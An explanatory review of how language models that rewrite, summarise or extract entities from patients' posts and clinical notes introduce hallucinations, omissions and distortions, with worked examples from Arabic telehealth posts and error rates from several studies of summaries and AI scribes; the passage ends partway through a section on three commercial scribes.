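# Hallucination and information loss when language models summarise or rewrite clinical text before it is used

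## Why is clinical text rewritten by a language model, and what counts as an error?

Clinical text is what patients and clinicians write about illness, such as a post on a health forum, a question sent through a hospital's patient portal or a doctor's progress note. Developers now often pass this text through a large language model before anyone uses it. The model cleans it up, shortens it or reduces it to a list of symptoms and drugs. The result then goes to a clinician or to a second program, such as one that predicts what kind of disease the patient has. Rewriting can save reading time and make the second program more accurate, but decisions may then be based on the model's version instead of the original text.

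A large language model predicts the most probable continuation of a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), as *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* explains. To get a rewrite, a developer gives the model, here called the rewriter, an instruction and the original message, called the source text. The rewriter produces a new version one token at a time, based on what is probable given the instruction, the source text and the patterns it learned in training. Nothing in this procedure forces it to copy the source text. The source text usually has the most influence, but a phrase that often accompanies diabetes can appear in the rewrite of a post about diabetes even if the patient didn't write it.

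Developers try to prevent the model from adding information through the instruction they give it. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) includes an instruction for rewriting patients' "long, messy questions" as a single question of at most 15 words, with the line "Do NOT add new information". Such a line makes additions less likely but cannot rule them out.

### Why developers want the text changed

Patients' questions can be hard for computers to process. *Biomedical Question Answering* (2021), a survey, lists spelling and grammar errors, non-standard medical terms and several concerns packed into one question. It also cites researchers who found that long questions led search programs to many wrong answers, and who responded by building a collection of about a thousand patient questions paired with short versions. Researchers were therefore trying to shorten patients' writing before the current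 generation of language models existed.

In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much messy language reduces a model's accuracy at naming a disease. They used a language model to write 3,600 sets of three patient narratives, each set describing the same symptoms in plain, rambling and very rambling form. In one very rambling account of psoriasis, the patient talks about a garden, a scarf and a new cat before returning to the dents in her nails. The team then trained three models to name the disease from the plain versions and tested them on all three versions. BERT, a small language model often trained to sort texts into categories, fell from 98.3% accuracy on the plain versions to 86.7% on the rambling ones and 79.2% on the very rambling ones. Flan-T5, another small model, fell less, from 97.1% to 87.1%.

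These figures show why clean text is appealing, but they are weaker evidence for rewriting than they look. The narratives are synthetic, and some seem exaggerated. More importantly, the models had trained only on plain text, so the drop reflects both the mismatch between training and test text and the difficulty of rambling language. Training on rambling text might have closed part of the gap without a rewriter, but the experiment did not test this.

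Two further reasons concern the classifiers. A team that works on patients' posts often has few labelled examples, and a classifier trained on so few can pick up accidental patterns, such as a greeting that happens to be common among patients with one disease. Models of the BERT family also typically accept no more than 512 tokens at a time, and hospital records can far exceed that limit. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) cites a finding that one patient in five arrives at hospital with a chart about as long as *Moby Dick*, some 206,000 words. A forum post of a few dozen words fits easily, so length is a poor reason to rewrite it.

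The practice has nonetheless become common. *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026) describes rewriting by a language model as improving data quality and accuracy by reducing noise. Calling text "noise" assumes that somebody already knows which parts of a message carry no medical information.

### Refinement, summarisation and entity extraction

Three kinds of rewriting recur in this work, and one short post can illustrate all three. *An Ensemble Classification Approach in A Multi-Layered Large Language Model Framework* (Hamdi, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) includes an Arabic post with an English translation. After a greeting, a 22-year-old man writes that he goes to the gym daily but sometimes feels weakness and muscle pain after training. He wants a specialist to advise on a treatment or vitamins to strengthen his nerves, and he gives his weight as 55 and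 his height as 169. Meta's Llama 3 rewrote the post.

*Refinement* corrects the language and removes what the model treats as irrelevant or vague. In the refined post, which is still a message in full sentences, the young man "sometimes suffers from muscle weakness after exercise" and seeks a specialist. The model has removed the greeting, his age and the muscle pain.

*Summarisation* shortens the text and keeps what the model selects as important. Here the result was "Muscle weakness after exercise. Age 22 years. Weight 55 kg. Height 169 cm." This time the output includes the age, but it again omits the pain.

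*Entity extraction*, also called named entity recognition, reduces the text to a list of items such as symptoms, conditions and drugs. The output was "Weakness and muscle pain after exercise", which kept the pain but omitted the age, weight and height.

The refined version, supposedly the least drastic of the three, lost a symptom that the bare list kept, so a method's name does not reliably indicate what will be missing. We cannot tell from a single example how often this happens.

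Any of these kinds can be extractive or abstractive. An extractive summary reproduces phrases from the source word for word, while an abstractive one puts the content into new sentences and may draw conclusions from it. Language models mostly write abstractively, which makes their output pleasant to read but harder to trace back to the source.

### From the source text to a decision

In its simplest form the whole arrangement looks like this:

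source text → rewriter → rewritten text → downstream classifier → label → decision

The downstream classifier is the model that receives the rewritten text and assigns a label, such as a disease type or a severity level. A person or another program then acts on the label, perhaps by sending the patient to a particular clinic.

Developers can give the downstream program either the rewritten text alone (*replacement*) or the source text and the rewritten text together (*augmentation*).

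*HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Hosen, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off in replacing the original text with a rewrite, although its downstream program was a search step and not a classifier. The system cut each patient's question to at most 15 words and then searched a hospital record for relevant sentences. When it searched with the patient's full narrative, it found 74.4% of the relevant sentences, and 50.6% of the sentences it picked were relevant. With the short question, it found only 64.5% of the relevant sentences, but 61.4% of its picks were relevant. A score that combines the two measures rose slightly, from 60.2 to 62.9, but whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed sentence does.

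Augmentation, which keeps the original text alongside the rewrite, is the more cautious design. Hamdi and colleagues used it, as did an earlier study of Arabic telehealth posts, *A Multi-Layered Large Language Model Framework for Disease Prediction* (Mohamed, Emad and Hamdi, 2025). If the rewriter drops a symptom, the original text still contains it, but any symptom the rewriter invents is also in the input. The combined text is also longer than the post alone, which defeats one of the purposes of rewriting.

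Versions of this pipeline exist in several settings. In telehealth, patients post complaints online and a classifier sorts them. Patients also send questions about their own hospital records, and a program looks for the answer. Hospitals summarise long notes for the next doctor. AI scribes draft consultation notes from a recording or transcript. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) developed a classification of errors for such summaries in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*.

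Research covers these settings very unevenly. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies. Half of them used intensive care data, and 87% handled only English. Findings from hospital notes may not apply to text as different as an Arabic forum post.

### Hallucination, omission and distortion

A *hallucination* is content in the rewritten text that the source text does not support. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwan whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had documented. The developers tightened the instructions and had nurses check every note, but they still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they displayed the recorded vital signs directly.

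An *omission* is a relevant fact in the source text that is missing from the rewritten text. Hosen and colleagues give the example of a patient's question that described pain and listed trihexyphenidyl, thorazine and cocaine. Their rewriter turned it into a question about the potential causes of "persistent chest pain" and left out all three drugs. The team notes that a clinician would have flagged that history at once.

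A *distortion* is a fact that the rewritten text keeps but with its meaning changed. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries of phone calls between doctors about suspected heart attacks. Several times, a doctor said that a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the summary listed it as given. Milder distortions occur in rewrites of patients' own text. The gym-goer asked for advice about a treatment or vitamins, but the refined version says he needs vitamins.

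These types of error can overlap. A sample consultation in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper by the scribe vendor Augnito, includes a patient who "smoked for about fifteen years". The generated note records a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, so the note implies that the patient smoked a pack a day, which the patient never said. One reviewer might call this an invented quantity, and another might call it a distorted duration. Terminology also varies. The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, a scoring form for doctors, uses "fabrication" for made-up facts and "falsification" for altered ones, and counts both as hallucinations. A published hallucination rate may therefore include distortions, which is one reason such rates range from 1.47% to 61.6% in the literature that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* surveys.

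The bigger dispute is over what counts as "support". *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts clinical information as hallucinated if the reference text neither contains nor entails it. But doctors routinely write down things that follow from a conversation only with some medical judgement. *Beyond Literal Summarization* sorts claims on a scale of direct statement, paraphrase, inference, unfounded addition and contradiction, and treats only the last two as hallucinations. Under this scheme, a note may say "likely peptic ulcer disease" when the patient has described burning stomach pain and a reliance on antacids. By contrast, the doctors who rated summaries for Wrenn and colleagues marked inferences as hallucinations even when they seemed clinically sound, because nobody on the call had said them. The researchers suggest scoring fabrication and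 valid inference separately in future.

Augnito's case is reasonable for a scribe's note, which a doctor will read and sign, although the company sells scribes and so has an interest in the more lenient count. The case is much weaker when the text goes to a disease classifier, where the stricter rule is safer. If the rewriter inserts "likely peptic ulcer disease" into a patient's complaint, it has already guessed the diagnosis that the classifier is meant to predict, and the classifier may simply learn to repeat that guess.

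### Faithful is not the same as true

All these definitions compare the rewritten text with its source and don't cover whether the source is medically correct. *Faithfulness* means agreement with the source, so a faithful text can be false if the source is wrong.

A post in the study by Mohamed and colleagues shows the difference between a faithful rewrite and a medically correct one. Someone writes about their 65-year-old mother, who has diabetes and high blood pressure, and says in the published translation that she takes Concor 5 "for her diabetes". Concor is a brand of bisoprolol, a beta-blocker, and Merck's patient leaflet, *CONCOR 5 mg or 10 mg Tablets* (2023), lists its uses as high blood pressure and angina. A rewrite that says she takes Concor for her blood pressure is more medically accurate but unfaithful, because a faithful rewrite would keep the writer's mistake.

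The rewriter should keep a known mistake because it cannot tell which half of the sentence is wrong. The mother may take Concor for her blood pressure, and her child may have confused its purpose. She may take a diabetes drug whose name the child has confused with Concor. Or she may be taking no diabetes drug, believing that Concor is one, which a doctor would urgently want to know. Silently correcting the sentence assumes the first explanation and hides the others. The Arabic has no punctuation at this point, so it could also mean that she takes two things, a diabetes treatment and Concor 5. In that case the translation, itself a form of rewriting, introduced the mistake.

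Evaluators of clinical summaries generally judge accuracy against the source record. Under the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, repeating a clinician's implausible statement is neither a fabrication nor a falsification. *CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting hallucinations in hospital discharge summaries, checks each sentence against the patient's record rather than general medical knowledge.

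### Who reads the result, and what they need from it

How much an error matters depends partly on who uses the text next. A clinician with the original at hand can notice something odd and look it up. Wrenn and colleagues point out that this protection is limited, because a doctor can reinterpret vital signs if the summary includes the numbers but has nothing to check a false report about a drug against. They suggest that summaries quote the transcript for critical facts, but a busy reader may not check.

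When a rewrite replaces the original text, a downstream classifier cannot check it against the original. It treats an invented symptom exactly like a real one, and the label it returns does not show that the symptom was invented. Hosen and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own system, where a poor rewrite of the question can harm the search for evidence and then the answer. An error can sometimes matter less to a classifier than to a human reader, however, because a wrong detail does no harm to the classification if it has no influence on the label. Which details influence the label depends on the task.

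Omissions raise the same problem. Every summary leaves something out, and the doctors in the phone-call study often praised the model for filtering out talk that did not matter. But they also gave thoroughness one of the two lowest average scores, 4.4 out of 5, and Wrenn and colleagues could not say whether this reflected real loss or just the nature of summaries. The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument classifies omissions by how much they matter to the intended reader. If a specialist recommends that the family doctor arrange a bone density scan, leaving that out is a "pertinent" omission, because the family doctor has to act. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, the omission is only "potentially pertinent".

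Similarly, a rewrite meant for a classifier needs a stated purpose, because which facts matter depends on what the classifier predicts. The gym-goer's age may make little difference when a program chooses between orthopaedics and internal medicine, but more when it estimates how serious his weakness is. Hosen and colleagues acknowledge that emotional context often signals what patients need, even though expressions of worry seem irrelevant when a program sorts complaints by organ. Rewriting instructions do not always reflect this. For example, the hard rules in the *sebis* prompt forbid new information and cap the length at 15 words, but they do not specify any kind of fact that must be kept.

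## What happens to a patient's message when it is refined, summarised or reduced to a list?

Mohamed and colleagues printed one patient's post beside the three versions that Llama 3 made of it, so a reader can check which facts each version kept. It is the post about the 65-year-old mother with diabetes and high blood pressure who takes Concor 5. Her child writes that her bowels are irregular, with diarrhoea at some times and constipation at others, and that her abdomen now feels bloated and she has a tendency to vomit. She has taken a laxative, which helps her go to the toilet, but otherwise the problem continues. The child asks what the cause is and which medicine would suit her.

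### What Llama 3 kept of two posts

Without the two questions, the post contains eleven facts.

| Fact in the post | Refined text | Summary | Entity list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 65 | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Diabetes | Kept, but as a symptom | Lost | Lost |
| High blood pressure | Kept, but as a symptom | Lost | Lost |
| Takes Concor 5 | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Irregular bowels | Kept | Kept | Kept |
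| Diarrhoea at times | Kept, without "at times" | Kept | Kept, without "at times" |
| Constipation at times | Kept, without "at times" | Kept | Kept, without "at times" |
| Bloating | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Tendency to vomit | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Has taken a laxative | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Laxative helps | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| **Facts kept** | **8 of 11** | **5 of 11** | **5 of 11** |

The refined text kept the most information, but it omitted both drugs and listed the two chronic diseases under "Symptoms", next to bloating and nausea. A doctor would not be misled by the wrong heading, but a classifier might overestimate severity if it has learned that longer lists of symptoms go with worse illness.

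The summary and the entity list kept the same five facts, all of them symptoms. Entity extraction should also pick out conditions and drugs, but the list omits the two conditions and two drugs named in the post. The child's questions are missing from all three versions.

The Arabic may name a diabetes treatment and Concor as two separate drugs. If so, the post has twelve facts, and every version lost three drugs instead of two.

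Most of the missing facts are relevant to a bowel complaint. Laxatives can cause diarrhoea, so the mother may be constipated and have diarrhoea only because of the treatment. If the text leaves out the laxative, her constipation and diarrhoea seem to alternate on their own, which sounds more like irritable bowel syndrome. Long-standing diabetes can damage the nerves that control the gut, and metformin, a common diabetes drug, often causes diarrhoea. Concor can cause nausea, diarrhoea and constipation. Age also matters, because doctors are quicker to test for bowel cancer when a 65-year-old's bowel habit changes than when a 25-year-old's does. We can't tell from the post which explanation is right, but a reader of the summary would have no reason to consider most of them.

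Because the researchers used augmentation, their classifiers still received the lost facts in the original post.

Hamdi and colleagues printed the gym-goer's post in the same way, and here the three versions differ more from one another.

| Fact in the post | Refined text | Summary | Entity list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Goes to the gym daily | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Weakness | Kept | Kept | Kept |
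| Muscle pain | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Only sometimes | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| After training | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Wants to see a specialist | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Asks about a treatment or vitamins | Changed: he needs vitamins | Lost | Lost |
| Weight 55 | Kept | Kept, with "kg" added | Lost |
| Height 169 | Kept | Kept, with "cm" added | Lost |
| **Facts kept unchanged or with only a unit added** | **6 of 10** | **5 of 10** | **3 of 10** |

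None of the versions mentions that he trains every day, though exercise is an obvious thing to ask about when somebody has sore, weak muscles. Only the refined text kept the word "sometimes", so the other two make an occasional problem sound constant. His request for advice about vitamins also became a statement that he needs them.

The units in the summary are a very small case of hallucination. The young man did not write "kg" or "cm". The model added them from general knowledge. Both are almost certainly right, and they make the text clearer, but the more serious additions described below arise in the same way.

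The researchers probably chose both posts because they thought that these examples showed the method working.

### Why facts disappear

One likely cause is the instruction Mohamed and colleagues gave Llama 3 to delete "the vague parts of the material". Patients are often vague about things that matter. "Sometimes" and "a tendency to vomit" are both vague, but the mother's child may have no more exact way to describe what is happening. A model following such an instruction has to guess which vague words matter medically. The instruction doesn't explain why Llama 3 also dropped the laxative from all three versions, since that detail wasn't vague. The model may have treated the drug as background to the complaint.

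Tight length limits cause other losses. In the two standard collections of patients' questions paired with short versions, the average question shrinks from about 60 or 66 words to 10 or 11. In *FocusMed*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on such pairs and examined its mistakes. One patient asked whether methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, was connected with certain symptoms. The model's short version left out methotrexate and asked about drug side effects in general. Another patient asked about a link between multiple chemical sensitivity and gadolinium, a metal in some MRI contrast agents. The model's version asked only what causes multiple chemical sensitivity. In both cases the rewrite removed the substance the patient suspected, so a doctor could answer the short question correctly without helping the patient.

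Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model first list what the question is about, using at most two drugs and two symptoms. This cap worked best in their experiments, but they judged their system, FocusMed, largely by how closely its output matched short questions written by experts. For the mother's post, such a list would leave out diabetes, high blood pressure and more than half of the symptoms. FocusMed keeps the original question alongside the list, so the cap itself deletes nothing, but it would be a bad rule for a pipeline that passes on only the list.

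Rewriting can also make a precise statement vague. One patient had had flu-like symptoms for more than 13 days, but both the ordinary model and the improved system, FocusMed, replaced the duration with "prolonged" or "persistent".

Earlier models also caused such losses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FAMESUMM*, checked 300 summaries by earlier systems, drawn equally from patients' questions, radiology reports and Chinese online consultations, and found faithfulness errors in 47% of them. In one, a parent's question about what to give an 8-month-old for constant vomiting became "What are the treatments for vomiting?", which omits the child's age even though babies and adults are treated quite differently for vomiting. In another, somebody with a positive covid-19 test asked when it would be safe to return to work, and the system produced "What are the treatments for covid-19?" Several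 of their examples begin with the same words, a formula the systems seem to have learned from the thousand or so pairs on which they were trained.

Facts that a text only implies are also easy to lose. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the outpatient notes of 329 patients at a Brazilian university hospital. For each patient, the model had to fill in a form with 14 yes-or-no items, such as diabetes, smoking or fever. Clinicians, not patients, wrote these notes, but the task is a strict form of entity extraction. When a note recorded regular use of metformin without the word "diabetes", the models sometimes failed to mark diabetes as present.

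One of the notes shows that a yes-or-no form can represent a patient poorly. The clinician wrote that the patient denied having diabetes, but also recorded long-term metformin use and an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 7%, both of which suggest diabetes. Three models answered yes to whether the patient had diabetes, and two answered no. The team counted yes as correct, and medically it probably is, but a faithful rewrite would keep both the denial and the evidence against it.

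The form also doesn't show whether a condition was discussed. The reviewers who prepared the correct answers marked a condition as absent if the notes didn't mention it, so after extraction a patient who said she had no fever looks the same as one who was never asked. This rule is common in such work, and de Jesus and colleagues acknowledge its weakness.

What the illness means to the patient also tends to disappear. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* compared model-written summaries of transcribed conversations with reference summaries and concluded that current models are poor at capturing personal, emotional and value-based information. The paper suggests this may be because the medical text in the models' training data deals mostly with disease and its biology. The loss matters most if somebody later uses the summary to decide which treatment the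 patient would accept.

### How a fact can survive with a different meaning

Patients and doctors use different words, and a rewriter often translates between them, usually well. Mama and colleagues mention that clinicians have seen ChatGPT turn "feels like pins and needles in my arms" into paraesthesia, the right term. The Arabic post describes the mother as ill with "sugar and pressure", which any Arabic speaker would understand as diabetes and high blood pressure.

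Replacing a patient's phrase with a medical term risks narrowing its meaning. In the published English versions of the refined text and the entity list, the mother has "nausea". The Arabic versions still contain the original "tendency to vomit", so whoever translated the table made the change, not Llama 3, but it still illustrates the risk. Nausea is a feeling, whereas a tendency to vomit could mean that she feels sick or that she sometimes vomits, and a doctor would probably ask which.

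Translation in the other direction, from medical into plain language, may lose more. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, marked 9,184 findings in 1,200 sections and reports from American hospital and pathology records, along with the words that showed how sure the writer was. Three models released in 2025 then wrote a summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. When given a basic instruction, the models mentioned 50% to 55% of the findings in the summaries, but only 33% to 48% in the plain-language versions. Part of the gap may be a measurement error, because the software searched for the original term or a recognised synonym and could have missed an everyday paraphrase.

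In about two in five of the findings it kept, the model removed the word that signalled uncertainty and stated the finding as definite, for example by changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". It added doubt in about 2% or less. A stricter instruction to preserve hedged statements reduced the share made definite to 24–29% in the summaries, but only to 34–40% in the plain-language versions. About a third of the marked findings were denials, such as "no" or "denies", so these figures mix lost doubt with lost negation, either of which changes what a doctor would do next.

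The models seem able to tell how certain a writer is. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash short passages and asked how certain the writer was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. It can recognise a hedge and still drop it when writing a summary. The researchers suggest that models learn to drop hedges from texts in which people often cut them for simplicity. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

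A study of AI scribes offers related evidence, though I would give it less weight than its size might suggest. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of scribe drafts with the notes that clinicians finally signed. Within reworded sentences, clinicians introduced hedging where the draft's wording had none in 4,803 sections, and removed it entirely in 3,135. The most frequent swap was from "likely" to "possibly". This fits the idea that the drafts overstated certainty. But the clinicians' wording was also longer, so more hedging terms could appear by chance, and the list of those terms included ordinary words such as "or" and "if". The study also did not compare the notes with what the doctor said in the room, so a doctor who added "possibly" may have been restoring a lost hedge, or may have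 become less sure by the time of signing.

Losing a single word such as "not" can reverse a statement's meaning. In one of the Chinese consultations that Zhang and colleagues examined, a 19-year-old asked whether tests can detect pneumoconiosis, a lung disease from inhaled dust, before it causes symptoms. The doctor replied that they cannot, but the system's summary gave the opposite answer. Numbers can be garbled too. The system recorded the height of a 17-year-old who was 176 cm tall as an impossible 1717 cm, apparently because it ran the age and the height together.

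When a message mentions family history, the model must also work out whose illness it is. The Brazilian team gives the example of a patient who "denies a family history of heart disease" but reports that a grandfather had a heart attack. This sentence contradicts itself and would slow a human reader too. Sentences of this kind often led models to mark a condition as present when it was not. Models made the same mistake with diagnoses that a clinician had mentioned only as possibilities.

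Summaries can turn a patient's question into a statement. In another Chinese consultation, a patient asked whether a condition, if poorly controlled, could also give the baby cerebral palsy, and the summary stated that it would. Zhang and colleagues found this type of error in fewer than 1% of their summaries, but it may be more common in summaries of patients' posts, since so many of them are questions. A parent who asks "could this be meningitis?" is reporting a fear, not a diagnosis, and an entity list that contains only "meningitis" loses that distinction.

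### Where invented details come from

The most common error in the 2023 sample, at 18%, was a stock sentence from the training data. For one chest X-ray, the system wrote that there was no evidence of an acute heart or lung problem, but the radiologist's summary reported a sign of a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Most chest X-ray reports in the training data presumably contained a similar sentence, so the system was likely to write it even though it was false for this patient.

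A model can also learn from its training examples to add facts that are not in the source. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the human-written summaries in their collections contained medical terms absent from the source. A doctor who summarises a consultation may well include something they know from elsewhere.

Larger models have more outside knowledge to draw on, and the doctors who compared the systems noticed that GPT-3, which is now very old, added outside facts more often than the smaller models did. One patient described an outbreak of red, raised sores with "bulbs of liquid" on the back, shoulder and arms. GPT-3 turned this into a question about a skin infection caused by staphylococcus bacteria, which nobody had mentioned. The question left out the description of the sores and gave a guess at the diagnosis instead.

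A subtler case comes from Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*. Seven British family doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records, and GPT-4 and a doctor each summarised every record in about 100 words. In one summary, GPT-4 reported a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The doctor in the record had actually raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose of metformin, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. Such errors are hard to notice because worsening control is the usual reason for a higher dose, and a model that fills gaps with the usual explanation will often be right.

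In the same study, raters found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. They called only this one of GPT-4's a hallucination. They also judged GPT-4 less likely to omit important information. But the doctors were much better at leaving out superfluous material, and a summary that includes more will naturally omit less.

A model can add symptoms even when asked to make a text messier. In the psoriasis example from Mama and colleagues, the plain account includes sensitive, easily irritated skin and dented nails. The very rambling one adds terrible itching, hives and a remark about the pollen count, which together sound rather like an allergy. If other rambling accounts also gained symptoms, part of the drop in the classifiers' accuracy, which is the paper's main result, came from changed medical content rather than messy language.

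Perhaps the clearest demonstration comes from a task that required no rewriting. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 3,650 radiology and pathology records from hospitals in Oxford and asked them to replace names, dates and other identifiers with labels and leave the rest alone. The prompt included the line "Do not output any additional text".

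Google's Gemma-7b added text anyway, including an invented injury from a month earlier and an invented doctor's appointment the next day. The researchers found made-up content throughout the outputs they examined. Meta's Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini added comments about the task and long runs of punctuation, and they deleted far too much, including diagnoses and symptoms. Even at the setting where Llama-3-8B did best, only about 8% of the words it treated as identifiers were identifiers. Giving these two models ten worked examples stopped the added text in the outputs the team checked, but Phi-3-mini still deleted too much.

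Kuo and colleagues saw no invented text from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but they read only 50 outputs for each model and setting, so they could have missed rare cases. Even if only small models invent text, the problem may persist, because hospitals often want small models that they can run on their own computers without sending records to an outside company. Llama 3, though not necessarily in the same size, is also the model that rewrote the Arabic posts.

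The researchers tested four specialised de-identification tools on the same records and found no invented text. These tools mark words for removal rather than compose sentences, so they have very little opportunity to invent text.

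## How often do these errors occur, and why do published counts differ?

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a range of hallucination rates, the lowest of which is 1.47%, from Asgari and colleagues. That figure is a percentage of sentences, but readers can easily mistake it for a percentage of notes.

The researchers used 25 practice consultations in which British clinicians had spoken with actors playing patients. In most of their 18 experiments, GPT-4 wrote a note for each consultation, with the instructions or the workflow changed each time. The experiments produced 450 notes in total. Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two comparing each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) held clinically relevant information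 that the note left out.

The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They rated 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major. The paper stresses this difference, which is fair when comparing single errors, but omissions were so much more common that the notes had 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

Both percentages pool results from several experiments, so neither describes a particular system. The total includes one experiment on notes that clinicians wrote and another that started from a deliberately bad note. It also includes a failed experiment in which GPT-4 first broke the transcript into a list of facts, which accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The omission rate looks small partly because its denominator is every sentence in the transcript, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain.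 The team worked at Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's own product. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023.

### From sentences to whole notes

A small error rate per sentence means a much larger error rate per note. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and errors occur independently, a 25-sentence note has about a 69% chance (0.9853^25) of containing none, so about 31% of such notes would contain at least one. Real errors tend to cluster in the same notes, so the true share is probably somewhat lower.

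In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) counted the summaries that contained each type of error. They drew 100 adult visits at random from an emergency department in San Francisco and used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to turn each doctor's note of about 800 words into a discharge summary of about 235. Two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary. They found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and relevant omissions in 47%. In 10%, the summary contradicted the note, for example by reporting a positive result for an eye-movement test that had been negative. These groups overlap, and a third of the summaries had no errors. With the older GPT-3.5, many more summaries contained hallucinations (64%), but only slightly more had relevant omissions (50%).

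Counting hallucinations per summary instead of per sentence can't explain the whole gap between 1.47% and 42%. At Asgari and colleagues' rate, a summary would need about 37 sentences to have a 42% chance of containing a hallucination, and a 235-word summary with that many sentences would average only about six words per sentence.

Part of the remaining difference comes from the source text. The hospital removed identifying details from the notes before researchers could use them, and seems to have removed some medical words too. GPT-4 filled in the blanks, in one case with "headache". Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues categorised, 15 were of this kind, although the prompt told the model to add nothing that was not in the note. Most of the others were typical discharge summary content, such as specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged (11 cases) or advice on when to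 come back (7). Patients' posts have no blanked-out words, so 42% is probably too high an estimate for them. But patients leave other gaps, such as a misspelled drug or a forgotten test result, and a model might fill those too.

Most of the errors were mild. A senior emergency doctor scored each one for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, GPT-4 filled a blank with a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke" when the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions of a stroke alert and an eye-pressure measurement.

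Omissions had a higher average harm score than hallucinations (0.67 against 0.42), the reverse of the order that Asgari and colleagues reported. This may reflect what GPT-4 invented in each study, since standard discharge advice does little damage even when a model makes it up. The scores are also one doctor's opinion about patients who were well enough to go home. They concern text read by a person, whereas a classifier that sorts complaints by disease would take "likely due to a stroke" as strong evidence.

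Smaller models make errors of a different kind. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,900 German reports of mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from a blocked brain artery after a stroke. The training reports included their conclusions, and the models then wrote conclusions for another 100 reports. A radiologist in training checked the output of the four best models and consulted an experienced colleague on doubtful cases. All four models had seven to nine billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run itself. Between 23% and 25% of their conclusions contained a hallucination. About 45% of these hallucinations put the treated artery on the wrong side of the head, and another 31% named the wrong artery. These are mostly distortions in the sense used here, because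 the original radiology report did name an artery and a side.

Even 25% is too low an estimate of how many summaries had something wrong. Mistral 7B, for instance, had 23 summaries counted as hallucinated, but in 32 of the 79 cases where it named an artery, the answer was not completely right. Omissions were more frequent. Of the 53 reports with important additional information, such as a complication, the models mentioned it in 25% to 38%. In one case the patient had bled during the procedure, but all four models wrote that there had been no complications.

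### A census of three AI scribes

All these models are now old or small. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which they don't name, on the same 142 consultations in June and August 2026. The consultations were 57 British ones with actors as patients, from the collection that Asgari and colleagues had used, 45 simulated American clinic visits, and 40 that the researchers wrote themselves. One scribe produced two versions of each note, and the study covered 565 notes in all.

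Language models did most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, eleven times for a specific kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute all 5,898, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and a third model decided when the two disagreed. After this step, 618 findings remained, in 177 notes (31.3% of all notes).

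Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, since many findings describe the same mistake. If 265 errors had fallen at random across 565 notes, about 37% of the notes would have had at least one. The actual share was 31%, which suggests that errors cluster somewhat, but that treating them as independent is a reasonable approximation.

The largest group of findings (111) concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible on the recording, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In another consultation, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose.

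Invented identities were the next largest group, with 93 findings. A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". Another, whose name nobody could make out, became "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

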